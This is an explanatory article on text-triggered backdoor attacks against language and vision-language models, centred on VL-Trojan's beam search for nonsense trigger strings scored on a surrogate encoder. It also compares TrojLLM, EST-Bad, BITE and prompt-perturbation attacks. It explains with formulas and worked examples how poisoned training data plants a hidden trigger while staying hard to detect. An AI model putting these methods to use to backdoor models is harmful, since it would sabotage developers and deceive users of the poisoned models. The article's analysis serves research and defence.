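# Searching for backdoor text triggers character by character, without access to the target model

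## What is a text-triggered backdoor, and what can the attacker see?

A backdoor attack trains a machine-learning model to behave normally except when a chosen pattern, the trigger, appears in its input. In a text-triggered backdoor, the trigger is a piece of text, such as a rare word, a whole sentence or a meaningless run of characters. Attackers usually plant backdoors by data poisoning, which means adding or altering examples in data that someone else uses to train the model. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) trace the technique to BadNets, a 2017 attack. Its inventors added a small patch to some training images and changed the labels of those images to a class they had picked. The resulting classifier put any image with the patch into that class.

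Some trigger strings may work better than others, but an attacker who cannot inspect the target model (the model someone later trains on the poisoned data) cannot directly find out which. *VL-Trojan* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2024) proposed building the string one character at a time and keeping the characters that most change how a stand-in model represents the text.

### A captioning model that names the wrong object

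Suppose a user uploads a picture of a dog on a beach to a model that writes captions for photographs. The user asks what the picture shows and gets a caption about a dog. The user then asks the same question with a certain nonsense string in it, and the caption describes a banana. Liang and colleagues used this outcome in their experiments on OpenFlamingo, an open-source vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and produces text.

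The attacker starts by settling on a trigger and on the output it should produce. Next comes the data. Each training example in *VL-Trojan* has three parts: an image, an instruction and a response. The attacker picks a few examples, inserts the string into the instruction and replaces the response with a caption that names a banana. (Liang and colleagues also add a pattern to the image, which makes theirs a bimodal trigger, one with a text part and an image part.)

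The attacker then waits for somebody to use the data. Developers often turn to outside datasets because collecting such examples by hand takes a lot of labour. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make every response in the set more likely, including the altered ones. The string occurs almost only in the altered examples, so it becomes a reliable cue for "banana", while the untouched examples preserve the model's other behaviour. Once the model is in use, anyone who knows the string can put it into a question and get the false caption.

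The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the attacker has altered. Liang and colleagues altered 116 examples, or 0.5% of their captioning dataset, which implies a total of roughly 23,000. The same 116 came to only 0.16% of a larger dataset they used for another task, so a rate should be reported with the absolute count. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in language models of very different sizes. Those documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for a model with 600 million parameters and 0.00016% for one with 13 billion.

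Attackers who can only supply data have a reason to keep the poisoning rate low. A high rate can bias the model's predictions towards the attacker's chosen output even on ordinary inputs, which *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) lists as a sign of poisoning. Most earlier work used rates of 5% or below, according to *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues, 2026).

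### What counts as success

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the model gives the attacker's chosen output. For a classifier, that output is the chosen class, and for the captioning model in *VL-Trojan*, it is any wrong caption that contains the target word.

ASR is the main metric in most of this research, but it is not very informative by itself. The table shows four hypothetical models, each tested on 1,000 photographs without bananas.

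| Invented model | "Banana" with the trigger | "Banana" without it | "Banana" with a similar, harmless string | Accurate captions without the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 950 | 2 | 10 | 900 |
| B | 950 | 940 | 945 | 50 |
| C | 950 | 2 | 700 | 900 |
| D | 950 | 2 | 10 | 300 |

All four models have an ASR of 95%. Model A has a working backdoor. Model B outputs "banana" for nearly every input, so the trigger raises the rate by only one percentage point. Model C has a backdoor that ordinary users would soon set off by accident. Model D captions too badly to be deployed. Two more measurements are needed to tell them apart. Clean performance is how well the model does its proper job on inputs without the trigger. The false-activation rate is the share of those inputs that still yield the attacker's output. This rate is 94% for Model B. For Model C it is only 0.2% until the model is tested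 on strings that resemble the trigger, where it rises to 70%.

Both problems occur in real experiments. *VL-Trojan* is one of twelve attacks in *BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark that reports success with and without the trigger. Another of the twelve uses a simple image patch meant to make the VLM LLaVA-1.5 substitute one concept for another. It succeeded on 17.1% of inputs with the trigger, but 11.2% of inputs without it also counted as successes, so the patch accounts for about six percentage points.

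Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Stealthiness of Backdoor Attack against NLP Models*, found something closer to model C. They poisoned a film-review classifier. The trigger was a sentence about seeing the film with friends at a nearby cinema last weekend. Accuracy on clean reviews fell only from 93.46% to 93.41%, and the ASR was 95.97%. But shortened versions of the sentence, which reviewers often write, also set off the backdoor. One that mentioned only the friends did so 94.41% of the time, and one that mentioned only the cinema did so 39.59% of the time. Yang and colleagues proposed reporting this figure as the False Triggered Rate, measured by inserting parts of the trigger into clean inputs and counting how often the attacker's output appears.

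Liang and colleagues measure clean performance with CIDEr, which scores how closely a caption matches captions written by people and can exceed 100. On one test set, their poisoned model scored 87.19 and an unpoisoned one 87.17. But in *BackdoorVLM*, the poisoned LLaVA models score about 126 for captioning, while the clean model scores 106.1. The higher scores probably come from fine-tuning data that included captions of the same kind as the test, not from the poison. A fair comparison would be with a model tuned on the same data without the poison.

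The main results of *VL-Trojan* include CIDEr and ASR, but not a count of clean photographs captioned with "banana" or a test of similar strings. The steady CIDEr score makes a model like B very unlikely, but it cannot rule out one like C.

The person who receives the model cannot rule out a backdoor by testing its accuracy on held-out clean data, because the backdoor stays dormant there, as Omar (2023) points out in *Backdoor Learning for NLP*. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) demonstrates this for backdoors in small add-on modules for language models. As the number of poisoned examples rose from 15 to 23, the attack's success rate rose from barely measurable to above 90%, while clean accuracy stayed between 0.945 and 0.968.

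### Backdoors and adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input modified to fool a model that was trained normally. After training, the attacker looks for a change to the input, often a tiny one, that makes the model produce the wrong output. A backdoor attacker must poison the training data and later add the trigger to the input. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both.

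A backdoor and a weakness the model already had can look alike from outside. Researchers have found single perturbations that cause errors when added to most images, and some of these work on several different models. A text string might similarly cause errors in a captioning model that nobody has poisoned. If so, a high attack success rate (ASR) would partly reflect a weakness that existed before the poisoning.

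Feeding the same triggered inputs to an unpoisoned model shows how much of the effect comes from the poisoned training. When Yang and colleagues did this, their trigger sentence sent 95.97% of reviews to the wrong class on the poisoned classifier and 6.21% on a clean one. The clean classifier had 93.46% accuracy, so its ordinary mistakes would explain about that many errors. Nearly all of the effect therefore came from the training. The main results tables in *VL-Trojan* leave the trigger's success rate blank for the unpoisoned model. The omission probably matters little there, because an unpoisoned captioner is unlikely to produce "banana" in response to a nonsense string. It would matter more for an attack that aimed only for a wrong caption, since a string chosen to disturb an encoder may also disturb a clean model.

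### What "black-box" covers

In papers on backdoors, "black-box" generally means that the attacker cannot see a model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), its architecture, or its gradients, which show how a small change in the input or the parameters would change the output. Papers differ widely in what access the attacker does have, so a claim that an attack works "in the black-box setting" means little without those details.

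| What the attacker has | What it allows | Label |
|---|---|---|
| All parameters of the target | Calculating directly which triggers affect the model most | White-box |
| One component, such as the image encoder | Fitting the trigger to that component and guessing about the rest | "Limited access" in Liang and colleagues; gray-box in the terms of Vassilev and colleagues |
| The target's answers to queries | Trying inputs and comparing outputs | Black-box in Vassilev and colleagues |
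| A surrogate only | Designing the trigger on another model and hoping that it carries over | Black-box in Liang and colleagues |
| Some of the training data only | Inserting a trigger chosen by other means | Black-box in Das and colleagues and in Omar |

An attacker who cannot inspect the target model can use a surrogate model in its place, such as a public model of the same general kind. The attacker can measure anything on the surrogate, but the measurements apply to the target only to the extent that the two models respond alike.

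An attacker who poisons training data has to choose the trigger before anyone trains the target model, so there is no finished model to query. At best, the attacker can query the public model from which training will start.

The last row of the table also mixes up what an attacker can see and what an attacker can change. Das and colleagues use "black-box" for an adversary who can only poison the data, and "white-box" for one who builds the model and controls its training. But an attacker with no influence over the training may still know every parameter of the starting model, because many developers build on models whose parameters are public. *BackdoorVLM* avoids this confusion by classifying attacks as data-level or training-level. *VL-Trojan* is a data-level attack in all its experiments, whichever level of access Liang and colleagues assume.

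*VL-Trojan* itself uses "black-box" in two ways. In the experiments, black-box access to the target means that the attacker knows nothing about its architecture or parameters and works from a surrogate encoder. In the description of the search, the term refers to the text encoder that scores the candidate strings, where the attacker can submit a text and read the resulting numbers without needing gradients. The search therefore relies on a model the attacker can query, though that model need not be the target.

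### From text to numbers

A language model works on tokens, which are chunks of text from a fixed list. A common word is often a single token, while a meaningless string usually splits into several short ones. So changing one character in such a string can change how the neighbouring characters are grouped.

A text encoder is a network that turns a text into a list of numbers, called its embedding. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, and each can be pictured as an arrow in a space with that many dimensions. After training, the arrows for texts with similar meanings tend to point in similar directions. The standard measure of how closely two arrows align is cosine similarity, which is calculated by multiplying the two lists entry by entry, adding up the products, and dividing the sum by the product of the arrows' lengths.

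$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

A two-dimensional example shows how cosine similarity works. Suppose the question "What is in this picture?" has the embedding (3, 4), an arrow of length 5, and adding a harmless word moves it to (4, 3), also of length 5. Multiplying the matching coordinates and adding the results gives 3×4 + 4×3 = 24. Dividing by the product of the lengths, 5×5, gives a similarity of 0.96, so the two arrows point in nearly the same direction. If adding a different string moves the original embedding to (4, −3) instead, the sum is 12 − 12 = 0, so the similarity is 0 and the arrows are at right angles. A similarity of 1 means the same direction, and −1 means the opposite direction. Length doesn't affect the similarity, so (6, 8) has a similarity of exactly 1 with (3, 4).

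By this measure, the second string changes the encoder's representation of the question far more than the harmless word does, and the search in *VL-Trojan* favours strings that cause larger changes. This calculation alone doesn't show how a different model would respond to the same string.

A similarity value is also hard to interpret without knowing which encoder produced it. In *OpenFlamingo*, Gao, Awadalla and colleagues (2023) describe training data filtered with CLIP, a pair of encoders that place images and texts in one shared space. In one of their datasets, every image had a similarity of at least 0.28 to its caption. For another, they used a different version of CLIP and dropped images that scored below 0.24 against the accompanying text. A value near 0.3 therefore counted as a match between an image and a text, but it would indicate a drastic change between two versions of the same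 question.

### Inside a vision-language model

OpenFlamingo reproduces the design of *Flamingo* (2022), a VLM from DeepMind, and has three parts. The image encoder, taken from CLIP, turns a picture into a large set of features. Connecting layers pass these to the language model. One of them, the Perceiver resampler, condenses any number of features into a small fixed number of vectors (64 in the original Flamingo). The others, cross-attention layers, sit between the language model's layers and let each text position draw on the image vectors. The language model then produces the answer one token at a time, from the preceding text and the most recent image.

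Gao and colleagues released versions with 3 to 9 billion parameters. All use the same image encoder, but they differ in their language models and in the spacing of their cross-attention layers. The smallest version has one before every layer of the language model, while the largest has one for every fourth layer.

Gao and colleagues did not train these models to follow instructions about images. A user who wants that adds instruction tuning, a further stage of training on pairs of instructions and desired responses, here with images attached. *VL-Trojan* inserts the poisoned examples at this stage. The image encoder and the language model stay fixed during it, and only the layers connecting them change.

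Liang and colleagues argue that the fixed parts of the model are an obstacle for an attacker. Adding a small patch to a photograph hardly changes the output of a fixed image encoder. The connecting layers then receive two nearly identical inputs, one paired with a true caption and the other with "banana", so the two training examples conflict. A trigger in the question offers another way to distinguish the two cases, provided that it sufficiently changes how the model represents the text.

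OpenFlamingo, however, has no separate text encoder; the question's tokens go straight into the language model. An attacker who scores candidate strings with a text encoder such as CLIP's is therefore using a stand-in, even if they know the target's image encoder perfectly.

Other VLMs are trained differently. *BackdoorVLM* uses full-parameter fine-tuning by default, and at a poisoning rate of about 1%, a plain image patch still scored 0% on LLaVA when the goal was to make the model refuse to answer. This suggests that the fixed encoder is only part of the reason simple image triggers fail.

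## How does a character-by-character search produce a trigger?

The search in *VL-Trojan* starts with an empty string. It scores each candidate string by comparing the embeddings of a set of questions with and without it, and favours the candidate that gives the lowest average cosine similarity between the two.

### The score

With slightly simplified symbols, the formula that Liang and colleagues minimise is

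$$L(\delta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\cos\bigl(E(t_i+\delta),\,E(t_i)\bigr)$$

Here δ is the candidate string, $t_i$ is one of N clean instructions, and $t_i+\delta$ is the same instruction with the string added. E is the text encoder, so $E(t_i)$ is the embedding of the clean instruction. L is the average of the N similarities. An empty string would score exactly 1 because it leaves every instruction unchanged. The attacker wants the string with the lowest L within a fixed length limit, called the character budget.

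The formula averages over many instructions because the same string has to work in all the poisoned examples. But strings with the same average can differ in how evenly they work. If one string lowers the similarity to 0.70 for each of two instructions, and another lowers it to 0.45 for the first and 0.95 for the second, both average 0.70, even though the second string barely affects one of the instructions.

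The formula doesn't include an image, a response or any information about the target model, so an attacker could use the same string for any output, not just "banana". The search only looks for a string that stands out in the encoder's representation, on the theory that such a cue is easier for a model to learn.

A trigger may work better if it makes poisoned inputs similar to each other as well as different from clean ones. The objective for the image trigger in *VL-Trojan* has two parts. One pushes the embeddings of poisoned images away from those of clean images and their captions, and the other pulls the embeddings of poisoned images towards each other. With 0.25% of the training data poisoned, an image trigger made with only the first part had an attack success rate of 88.96% on COCO, a standard set of captioned photographs. Using both parts raised it to 96.68%. The text formula has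 no counterpart to the second part, so a string could get a low score by moving each question's embedding in a different direction, which would make it a less consistent cue. *VL-Trojan* does not test whether this happens.

### Trying characters instead of following gradients

An attacker designing an image trigger can use gradients to decide how to change each pixel. This works because a pixel's brightness can change by tiny amounts, whereas no letter is partway between "a" and "b". *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (2021) gives this as a reason why gradient methods do not directly apply to text, and Liang and colleagues give the same reason for using a search.

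Gradients are especially hard to use in a character search because most language models take tokens as input. An attacker with access to the gradients can estimate the effect of swapping one token for another. But a new character may replace several tokens at once, and the gradient for the old tokens is little help in estimating the effect of the new ones. Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024) note in *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* that an earlier method of rating characters by their gradients works only on models that take individual characters as input.

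The alternative is to try every character and compare the results. If there are 70 possible characters, the attacker adds each in turn to the questions, runs the altered questions through the encoder and calculates 70 scores. This requires only the encoder's outputs. The surrogates in *VL-Trojan* were versions of CLIP, whose parameters are public, so Liang and colleagues could have computed gradients for them. The search was mainly a way of dealing with discrete text, and needing only black-box access was an added benefit.

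*Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* calls the earlier searches over model outputs sub-optimal and proposes a gradient method, GBDA, which gets around the discreteness of text. Charmer, a later search method by Abad Rocamora and colleagues, repeatedly tries single-character changes to a sentence and keeps the one that pushes the model furthest towards an error. On a BERT model that sorts news stories by topic, Charmer changed the predicted class in 98.51% of cases and GBDA in 42.09%. The gap was not this large everywhere, since GBDA reached 97.97% on another dataset, but output-only search can compete with gradient methods.

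Charmer measures errors in the model it is attacking, which the *VL-Trojan* attacker cannot do. Its success therefore supports searching as a method, but not using a surrogate's cosine similarity as the search objective.

The two searches also differ in what they can change. Charmer can insert, delete or replace a character anywhere in a sentence. For a sentence of *l* characters and an alphabet of *k*, that allows up to (*k* + 1)(2*l* + 1) single changes. The question "What is in this picture?" has 24 characters, so an alphabet of 70 gives up to 3,479 changes. *VL-Trojan* only adds characters and leaves the existing words alone, so it has 70 options at each step. The question also remains readable, with some meaningless characters attached.

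### A worked example of beam search

The simplest version of the search is greedy. It picks the best first character, then the best second character to follow it, and so on. But the best first character may not begin the best string, so Liang and colleagues borrow from beam search, which keeps several partial strings at each step. The number it keeps is the beam width.

In each round, the search extends every string it has kept by each allowed character in turn, scores the results and keeps the best few for the next round. It also records the best string found so far, and returns that string when the search reaches the character budget.

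Take an invented alphabet of three characters and a budget of two. The table gives the scores, and lower is better.

| First character | Score alone | Followed by a | Followed by b | Followed by c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| b | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| c | 0.95 | – | – | – |

A search that keeps one string chooses "a" in the first round, because it has the lowest score, 0.80. It then tries "aa", "ab" and "ac" and ends with "ab" at 0.74. A search that keeps two strings also keeps "b", which had the second-lowest score in the first round. It then scores six strings instead of three and ends with "bb" at 0.60.

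Neither search scores any string that begins with "c", so both would miss "ca" if it had a score of 0.40. A search with a beam width of three would find it, but in this example that means trying every possible string.

Because the search keeps a record of the best string, it can return a trigger shorter than the maximum length when longer strings score worse. If all six two-character strings had scored above 0.80, the search would return "a", using only one of the two characters allowed.

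### What the search costs

With three characters and two steps, beam search only slightly reduces the number of strings to score, but the reduction grows quickly as characters and steps are added. In an invented case with 70 characters, five steps and a beam width of five, the first step scores 70 strings. Each of the other four steps extends five strings with each of the 70 characters, which makes 350 candidates per step. The total is 70 + 4 × 350 = 1,470 strings.

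There are 70⁵ strings of exactly five characters, or about 1.68 billion. A sixth character would add another 350 candidates to the beam search but multiply the number of possible strings by 70.

Scoring a candidate takes one encoder run per instruction. With 100 instructions, the beam search takes 147,000 runs, plus 100 for the clean versions. At 1,000 texts per second, that is about two and a half minutes. Scoring every five-character string the same way would take more than five years.

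The search covers only a tiny fraction of the possible strings. Only 350 of its 1,470 candidates have five characters, which is about one in 4.8 million of the strings of that length. It isn't guaranteed to find the best string, or even one nearly as good. It works well if good short strings tend to become good long strings when characters are added, but tokenization makes that assumption shaky.

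### Why one character can make the score jump

In the worked example, adding a second "b" took the score from 0.85 to 0.60. Jumps like this are plausible in a real encoder because an extra character can change how the tokenizer groups the characters around it. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) gives a harmless example in which the tokenizer encodes "development" as a single token. Inserting an "f" after the "l" splits the word into four tokens: "dev", "elf", "op" and "ment". The encoder no longer receives the familiar token, and one of the new ones, "elf", is an unrelated word.

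Regrouping can also merge fragments into one token. Suppose a search has reached "pictur", which a tokenizer might split into two fragments. Adding an "e" could produce the single token "picture", and the encoder would then receive an ordinary word. The score of "pictur" would have been a poor guide to the score of "picture", which is a good reason to keep more than one string at each step.

In *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026) measured how nine sentence encoders respond to damaged text. They dropped whole words or replaced characters at random, then checked how well each encoder's cosine similarities still matched human ratings of sentence similarity. Their fitted curves imply that the encoders keep about 86% of their original performance when 10% of the words are missing, but only about 42% to 57% when 10% of the characters are wrong.

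At the same rate of damage, replacing characters changed the token sequence 4 to 10 times as much as dropping words. This is partly because giving every character a 10% chance of changing alters about 41% of five-letter words, whereas dropping 10% of words affects only 10% of them. Changes to the token sequence don't fully explain the loss of performance. When Tao and colleagues compared cases with equal changes to the token sequence, removing an important word still altered the representation more than respelling one.

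The encoders differed more in their response to wrong characters than to missing words. The choice of encoder explained 60% of the variation for wrong characters, but only 14% for missing words. Models with the same tokenizer differed much less, and a model that processes individual characters was robust to the noise. The character tests altered existing words, while *VL-Trojan* adds new characters and leaves the words intact, so the numbers do not carry over directly. But they suggest that a string's score depends partly on the surrogate's tokenizer, which could affect whether the string has a similar effect on another model.

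### Gaps in the published description

The 2024 paper does not appear to state which characters the search may use, how many it may add or how many strings it keeps. An appendix gives the settings for training the captioning model, but not for the search. The experiments vary the poisoning rate, the model size, the number of examples in the prompt and the attacker's chosen response, but not the search settings. In the abstract of the 2025 journal version, Liang and colleagues announce public code, which may contain the missing values.

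These values affect how the search works. With a beam width of one, it would be a plain greedy search. An alphabet of lower-case letters gives 26 ways to extend a string, while the full Unicode standard gives more than 100,000, including many symbols that would look odd in a question about a photograph. Liang and colleagues say the limited character budget helps keep the trigger inconspicuous in a short question, but readers cannot judge that claim without knowing the budget.

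It is also somewhat unclear which encoder does the scoring. The image trigger's formula uses CLIP's text encoder, but the text trigger's formula has a different symbol, which the paper describes only as black-box access to "the text encoder". For the black-box experiments, Liang and colleagues made the text trigger with the same surrogate models as the image trigger, all versions of CLIP, so CLIP's text encoders are the most likely candidates.

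The pseudocode in the paper's appendix, a step-by-step outline of the search, has other problems. According to the main text, the string grows by one character per round, so all the candidates in a round should have the same length. But the pseudocode never clears its list of scored strings, so strings from earlier rounds are ranked against longer ones for a place in the beam.

This makes no difference in the worked example, because the two best strings after the second round, "bb" and "ba", both have two characters. But if every two-character string had scored above 0.85, "a" and "b" would still lead the list. The next round would extend them into the same six strings, with the same scores, and so would every round after that. The search would be stuck at "a" however large its budget. If it cleared the list, it would go on to three-character strings, one of which might score well below 0.80.

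The uncleared list may be a slip in the write-up. The pseudocode keeps a separate record of the best string so far, which is needed only if the list starts afresh each round. Otherwise the list would contain every string ever scored, with the best at the top. The pseudocode also leaves out the averaging over instructions that the formula includes. The program that Liang and colleagues ran may have both cleared the list and done the averaging.

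The paper also describes the trigger's position in two ways, and this mismatch is harder to explain as shorthand. The pseudocode scores each string at the end of the instruction, but Liang and colleagues write that in their experiments they "randomly interweave" the trigger into the selected instructions, which seems to mean they inserted it at random places. A string in the middle of a question has different neighbours, so its characters may form different tokens, and the words after it may change its effect on the embedding. The score from the search would then apply to only one of the positions in the training data, and the paper gives no scores for the others.

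### The same idea in attacks on image generators

Before *VL-Trojan*, QF-Attack (2023) had already used extra characters to push a text embedding away from its original direction. Its target was Stable Diffusion, which generates pictures from written prompts and uses CLIP's text encoder to represent them. QF-Attack searches for five added characters that shift this representation so that the picture no longer matches the original prompt. A targeted version tries to remove one chosen object from the picture and leave the rest unchanged. Liang and colleagues do not cite QF-Attack, so they may have had the idea independently.

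The attack is "query-free" in the sense that the attacker never has to run Stable Diffusion during the search. The attacker does query the text encoder repeatedly, which may be why *CAHS-Attack* (Xia, Dai and colleagues, 2025) labels the same attack "query-based".

QF-Attack and CAHS-Attack produce adversarial examples rather than planting a backdoor, so the altered prompt has to cause the wrong picture in a model that was not trained on poisoned data. They also get more direct information than *VL-Trojan* does, because CLIP's text encoder is part of the model they attack, not a stand-in.

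QF-Attack has three search methods. The greedy search chooses characters one at a time. The genetic search randomly changes a population of candidate strings and keeps the most disruptive ones. The third method, PGD, uses gradients. Xia and colleagues compared these with Auto-Attack, another gradient method, and with their own two-stage method, CAHS-Attack.

The first stage of CAHS-Attack is a genetic search that edits three characters inside the prompt. At each step it either tries a new character in a place it has already altered, or restores that place and alters another, so the number of edits never grows. The second stage adds three characters to the end by Monte Carlo tree search, which treats the possible endings as a branching tree. It completes a partial ending at random several times, uses the scores of the results to choose which branch to explore next, and keeps the best complete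 ending found. Unlike beam search, which judges a partial string only by its current score, this method gives some indication of where the string might lead, which helps when the score jumps suddenly.

The table shows the cosine similarity between the original and altered prompts. The short prompts all had the form "A photo of" plus the name of an object, and the long ones were detailed descriptions.

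| Attack | Uses gradients | Short prompts | Long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| QF-Attack, greedy | No | 0.721 | 0.818 |
| QF-Attack, genetic | No | 0.600 | 0.797 |
| PGD | Yes | 0.653 | 0.806 |
| Auto-Attack | Yes | 0.522 | 0.781 |
| CAHS-Attack, ending only | No | 0.622 | 0.799 |
| CAHS-Attack, edits only | No | 0.234 | 0.388 |
| CAHS-Attack, edits and a fixed ending | No | 0.212 | 0.367 |
| CAHS-Attack, complete | No | 0.185 | 0.328 |

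The genetic search, which uses no gradients, did better than PGD on both kinds of prompt, but Auto-Attack did better still. The greedy search did worst. Xia and colleagues do not report how many times each method ran the encoder, so some of the differences may be due more to the number of runs than to how well each method searches.

Most of CAHS-Attack's effect comes from editing the prompt. For short prompts, the edits alone lowered the similarity to 0.234, compared with 0.622 for the searched ending alone. This is expected when the prompt is "A photo of" and one object, because three edits can make the object's name unrecognisable. *VL-Trojan* is most similar to the ending-only version in the table, since both add characters without changing the original words.

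Searching for an ending brought a modest gain once the edits were in place. Xia and colleagues tried replacing the searched ending with one symbol repeated three times. On short prompts, this fixed ending lowered the similarity from 0.234 to 0.212, and the searched ending lowered it to 0.185. Nearly half of the improvement therefore came from adding any ending. On long prompts, the fixed ending accounted for about a third of the improvement.

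Changing a prompt's embedding did not always make the pictures worse. Xia and colleagues measured picture quality with the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares a set of generated images with real ones and rises as they diverge. Unaltered long prompts gave a distance of 17.950. Adding only an ending found by the search lowered the embedding similarity to 0.799, but the distance was 15.953, slightly better than before. The edits alone lowered the similarity to 0.388 and raised the distance to 29.872. Evidently, a moderate change in the embedding did not degrade Stable Diffusion's pictures. A backdoor might need a smaller change to activate, since poisoned training can teach a model to react to a difference that it would otherwise ignore.

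## How else can a trigger be chosen without the target's gradients?

*VL-Trojan* searches character by character and scores each string by how far it moves an encoder's representation of a question. Other published attacks also work without the target's gradients, but they search for words, prompts or ways of rewriting a whole text. They also guide the search with different signals, such as the target's answers, a clean stand-in model or word counts in the training data. An attacker usually needs more access to use signals that measure the backdoor more directly.

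### Scoring triggers by the target's answers

*TrojLLM* (Xue, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) searches for triggers by querying the target model. This is possible because the attack leaves the model's parameters unchanged and hides the backdoor in the prompt, the fixed text that tells the model what to do with each input. The attacker can therefore test candidate triggers on the finished model, unlike someone who poisons training data. For example, suppose a company sorts film reviews using a hosted language model and a prompt downloaded from a prompt-sharing site. If an attacker wrote the prompt, the classifier can work normally on most reviews but give the attacker's chosen label to any review that contains the trigger.

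TrojLLM uses reinforcement learning, in which a program makes choices and gradually favours those that earn higher rewards. The program here is a small language model that picks the trigger's tokens one at a time. The attacker adds the complete trigger to some inputs and computes a reward from the target's answers. The reward depends on a margin:

$$d=P(y^*)-\max_{y\neq y^*}P(y)$$

When there are two labels, a trigger's margin is the probability that the target gives to the label the attacker wants, minus the probability it gives to the other label. Suppose the attacker wants "positive". A trigger that raises "positive" to 0.45 and leaves "negative" at 0.55 has a margin of −0.10, while one that reaches 0.60 against 0.40 has a margin of 0.20. The first trigger fails, but its margin shows that it came close, which helps the search improve. The attacker needs the gradients of the small model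 that proposes triggers in order to train it, but doesn't need the target's gradients.

Searching for the prompt and the trigger together worked badly. On film reviews with the model RoBERTa-large, it gave 76.1% accuracy and an ASR of 52.9%. Xue and colleagues then fixed a rare trigger and searched only for the prompt, which raised the ASR to 98.1% but cut accuracy to 47.3%, no better than guessing between the two labels. The prompt had probably pushed nearly every review towards the attacker's label, with or without the trigger.

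The solution was to search in stages. The attack first finds a prompt that gives high accuracy, then keeps it fixed while searching for a trigger. Finally, it adds tokens to the prompt, rewarding both accuracy on clean inputs and success on triggered ones. On the same reviews, the trigger's success rate was 93.7% before this last stage and 96.7% after it.

Most of the success therefore came before anyone had poisoned the prompt, when the trigger was only an adversarial example. One of the published triggers is an ordinary word of praise, which might sway a film-review classifier even without a backdoor. Poisoning the prompt mattered more when the trigger was too short to work reliably on its own. In a test on news stories, a two-token trigger succeeded 70.33% of the time with the clean prompt and 94.43% after Xue and colleagues added two tokens to the prompt.

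They tested eight models on film reviews, using one-token triggers.

| Model | Accuracy on clean reviews | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 82.0% | 99.0% |
| DeBERTa-large | 80.9% | 98.6% |
| RoBERTa-large | 93.7% | 96.7% |
| GPT-2-large | 89.5% | 98.4% |
| GPT-J | 91.9% | 92.1% |
| GPT-3 | 83.1% | 99.9% |
| GPT-4 | 87.9% | 96.8% |
| Llama-2 | 90.4% | 88.2% |

These results are for models from 2023, and all five datasets in *TrojLLM* are for classification. A captioning model has no short list of labels to compare, so the attacker would need a different reward.

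Many hosted models return only an answer, without probabilities. Xue and colleagues handle this by giving the predicted label a probability of 1 and every other label 0. On any one input, a near miss then looks the same as a complete failure, but the average over several inputs still gives some guidance. The losses were small across four models, with average ASR falling from 94.9% to 93.7% and accuracy from 90.3% to 89.2%.

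### Optimising a word on a clean stand-in

In *Large Language Models are Good Attackers*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024) return to poisoned training data. Their attack, EST-Bad, assumes no access to the target model, so it searches for a trigger word using a surrogate model trained on clean data. The search looks for a word that gives the surrogate a low loss on the attacker's label when the word is in the text. This favours words that already mislead a clean model, on the theory that poisoned training can strengthen an existing weakness more easily than create a new one.

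This step does need gradients, but they come from the surrogate. The search begins with an ordinary word and computes the gradient *g* of the loss with respect to that word's embedding. For every other word in the vocabulary, it then estimates how much a swap would change the loss:

$$\Delta L\approx(e_{\text{new}}-e_{\text{current}})\cdot g$$

In a two-dimensional example, let *g* be (2, −1). A word that changes the embedding by (−1, 1) has an estimated effect of −2 − 1 = −3, so it should lower the loss. One that changes it by (1, 1) has an estimated effect of +1, so it should raise the loss. The estimate is reliable only for small changes, and replacing a word often changes the embedding a lot. EST-Bad therefore uses the estimates to make a shortlist, runs the surrogate on each word in it and keeps the best for the next round. Different random starts gave different words, and some worked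 better than others.

A language model then rewrites each chosen text so that the word fits naturally. EST-Bad reached an ASR of 91.6% on film reviews with 15 altered reviews, or 0.22% of the training set. On news stories, it reached 93.5% with about 30 altered stories, or 0.025% of the data. The target and the surrogate were both BERT models in these main experiments, which favours the attacker.

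At a poisoning rate of 0.3%, a fixed rare word scored 52.8% on the film reviews and EST-Bad scored 93.5%. The optimised word accounts for only part of this gap, because EST-Bad also selects which reviews to alter. An earlier version of the attack, which inserted its word without rewriting the sentence, scored slightly higher at 95.6%, but its text was much stranger. Perplexity, which is higher when a text is harder for a language model to predict, was about 864 for the plain insertions, 95 for the rewritten reviews and 296 for unaltered reviews.

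The selection step compares each text's embedding with and without the trigger by cosine similarity. The character search in *VL-Trojan* looks for a trigger that makes this similarity as low as possible. But when Li, Zeng and colleagues changed the labels of the poisoned texts, the texts with the highest similarity made the most effective poison. They argue that two nearly identical texts with different labels are a hard case for the model, and that the model learns more from hard cases. Liang and colleagues treat the same situation as a conflict that interferes with learning the backdoor.

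The two findings can both be right, because EST-Bad compares different texts with the same trigger, while the character search compares different triggers on the same texts. BERT's encoder can also normally change during fine-tuning, whereas the main parts of OpenFlamingo stay fixed. Still, the EST-Bad result means that low similarity does not always indicate good poison. Li, Zeng and colleagues found that low similarity helped only in the clean-label setting, where the attacker alters texts that already have the desired label, without changing the label.

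### Choosing words from the training data

Gupta, Yan and Ren (2022), in *BITE*, choose trigger words without consulting a target or a surrogate classifier. They count how often each word appears with each label and look for words that they can tie more closely to the label they want. Their score is

$$z(w)=\frac{\hat p(w)-p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/f(w)}}$$

Here $p_0$ is the share of all training texts that have the attacker's label, $\hat p(w)$ is that share among texts containing the word *w*, and $f(w)$ is the number of texts containing it. Suppose half of all reviews are positive, and a word appears in 100 reviews, 50 of them positive, so its score is 0. If the attacker adds the word to 100 more positive reviews, 150 of the 200 reviews containing it are then positive, and the score rises to about 7.1.

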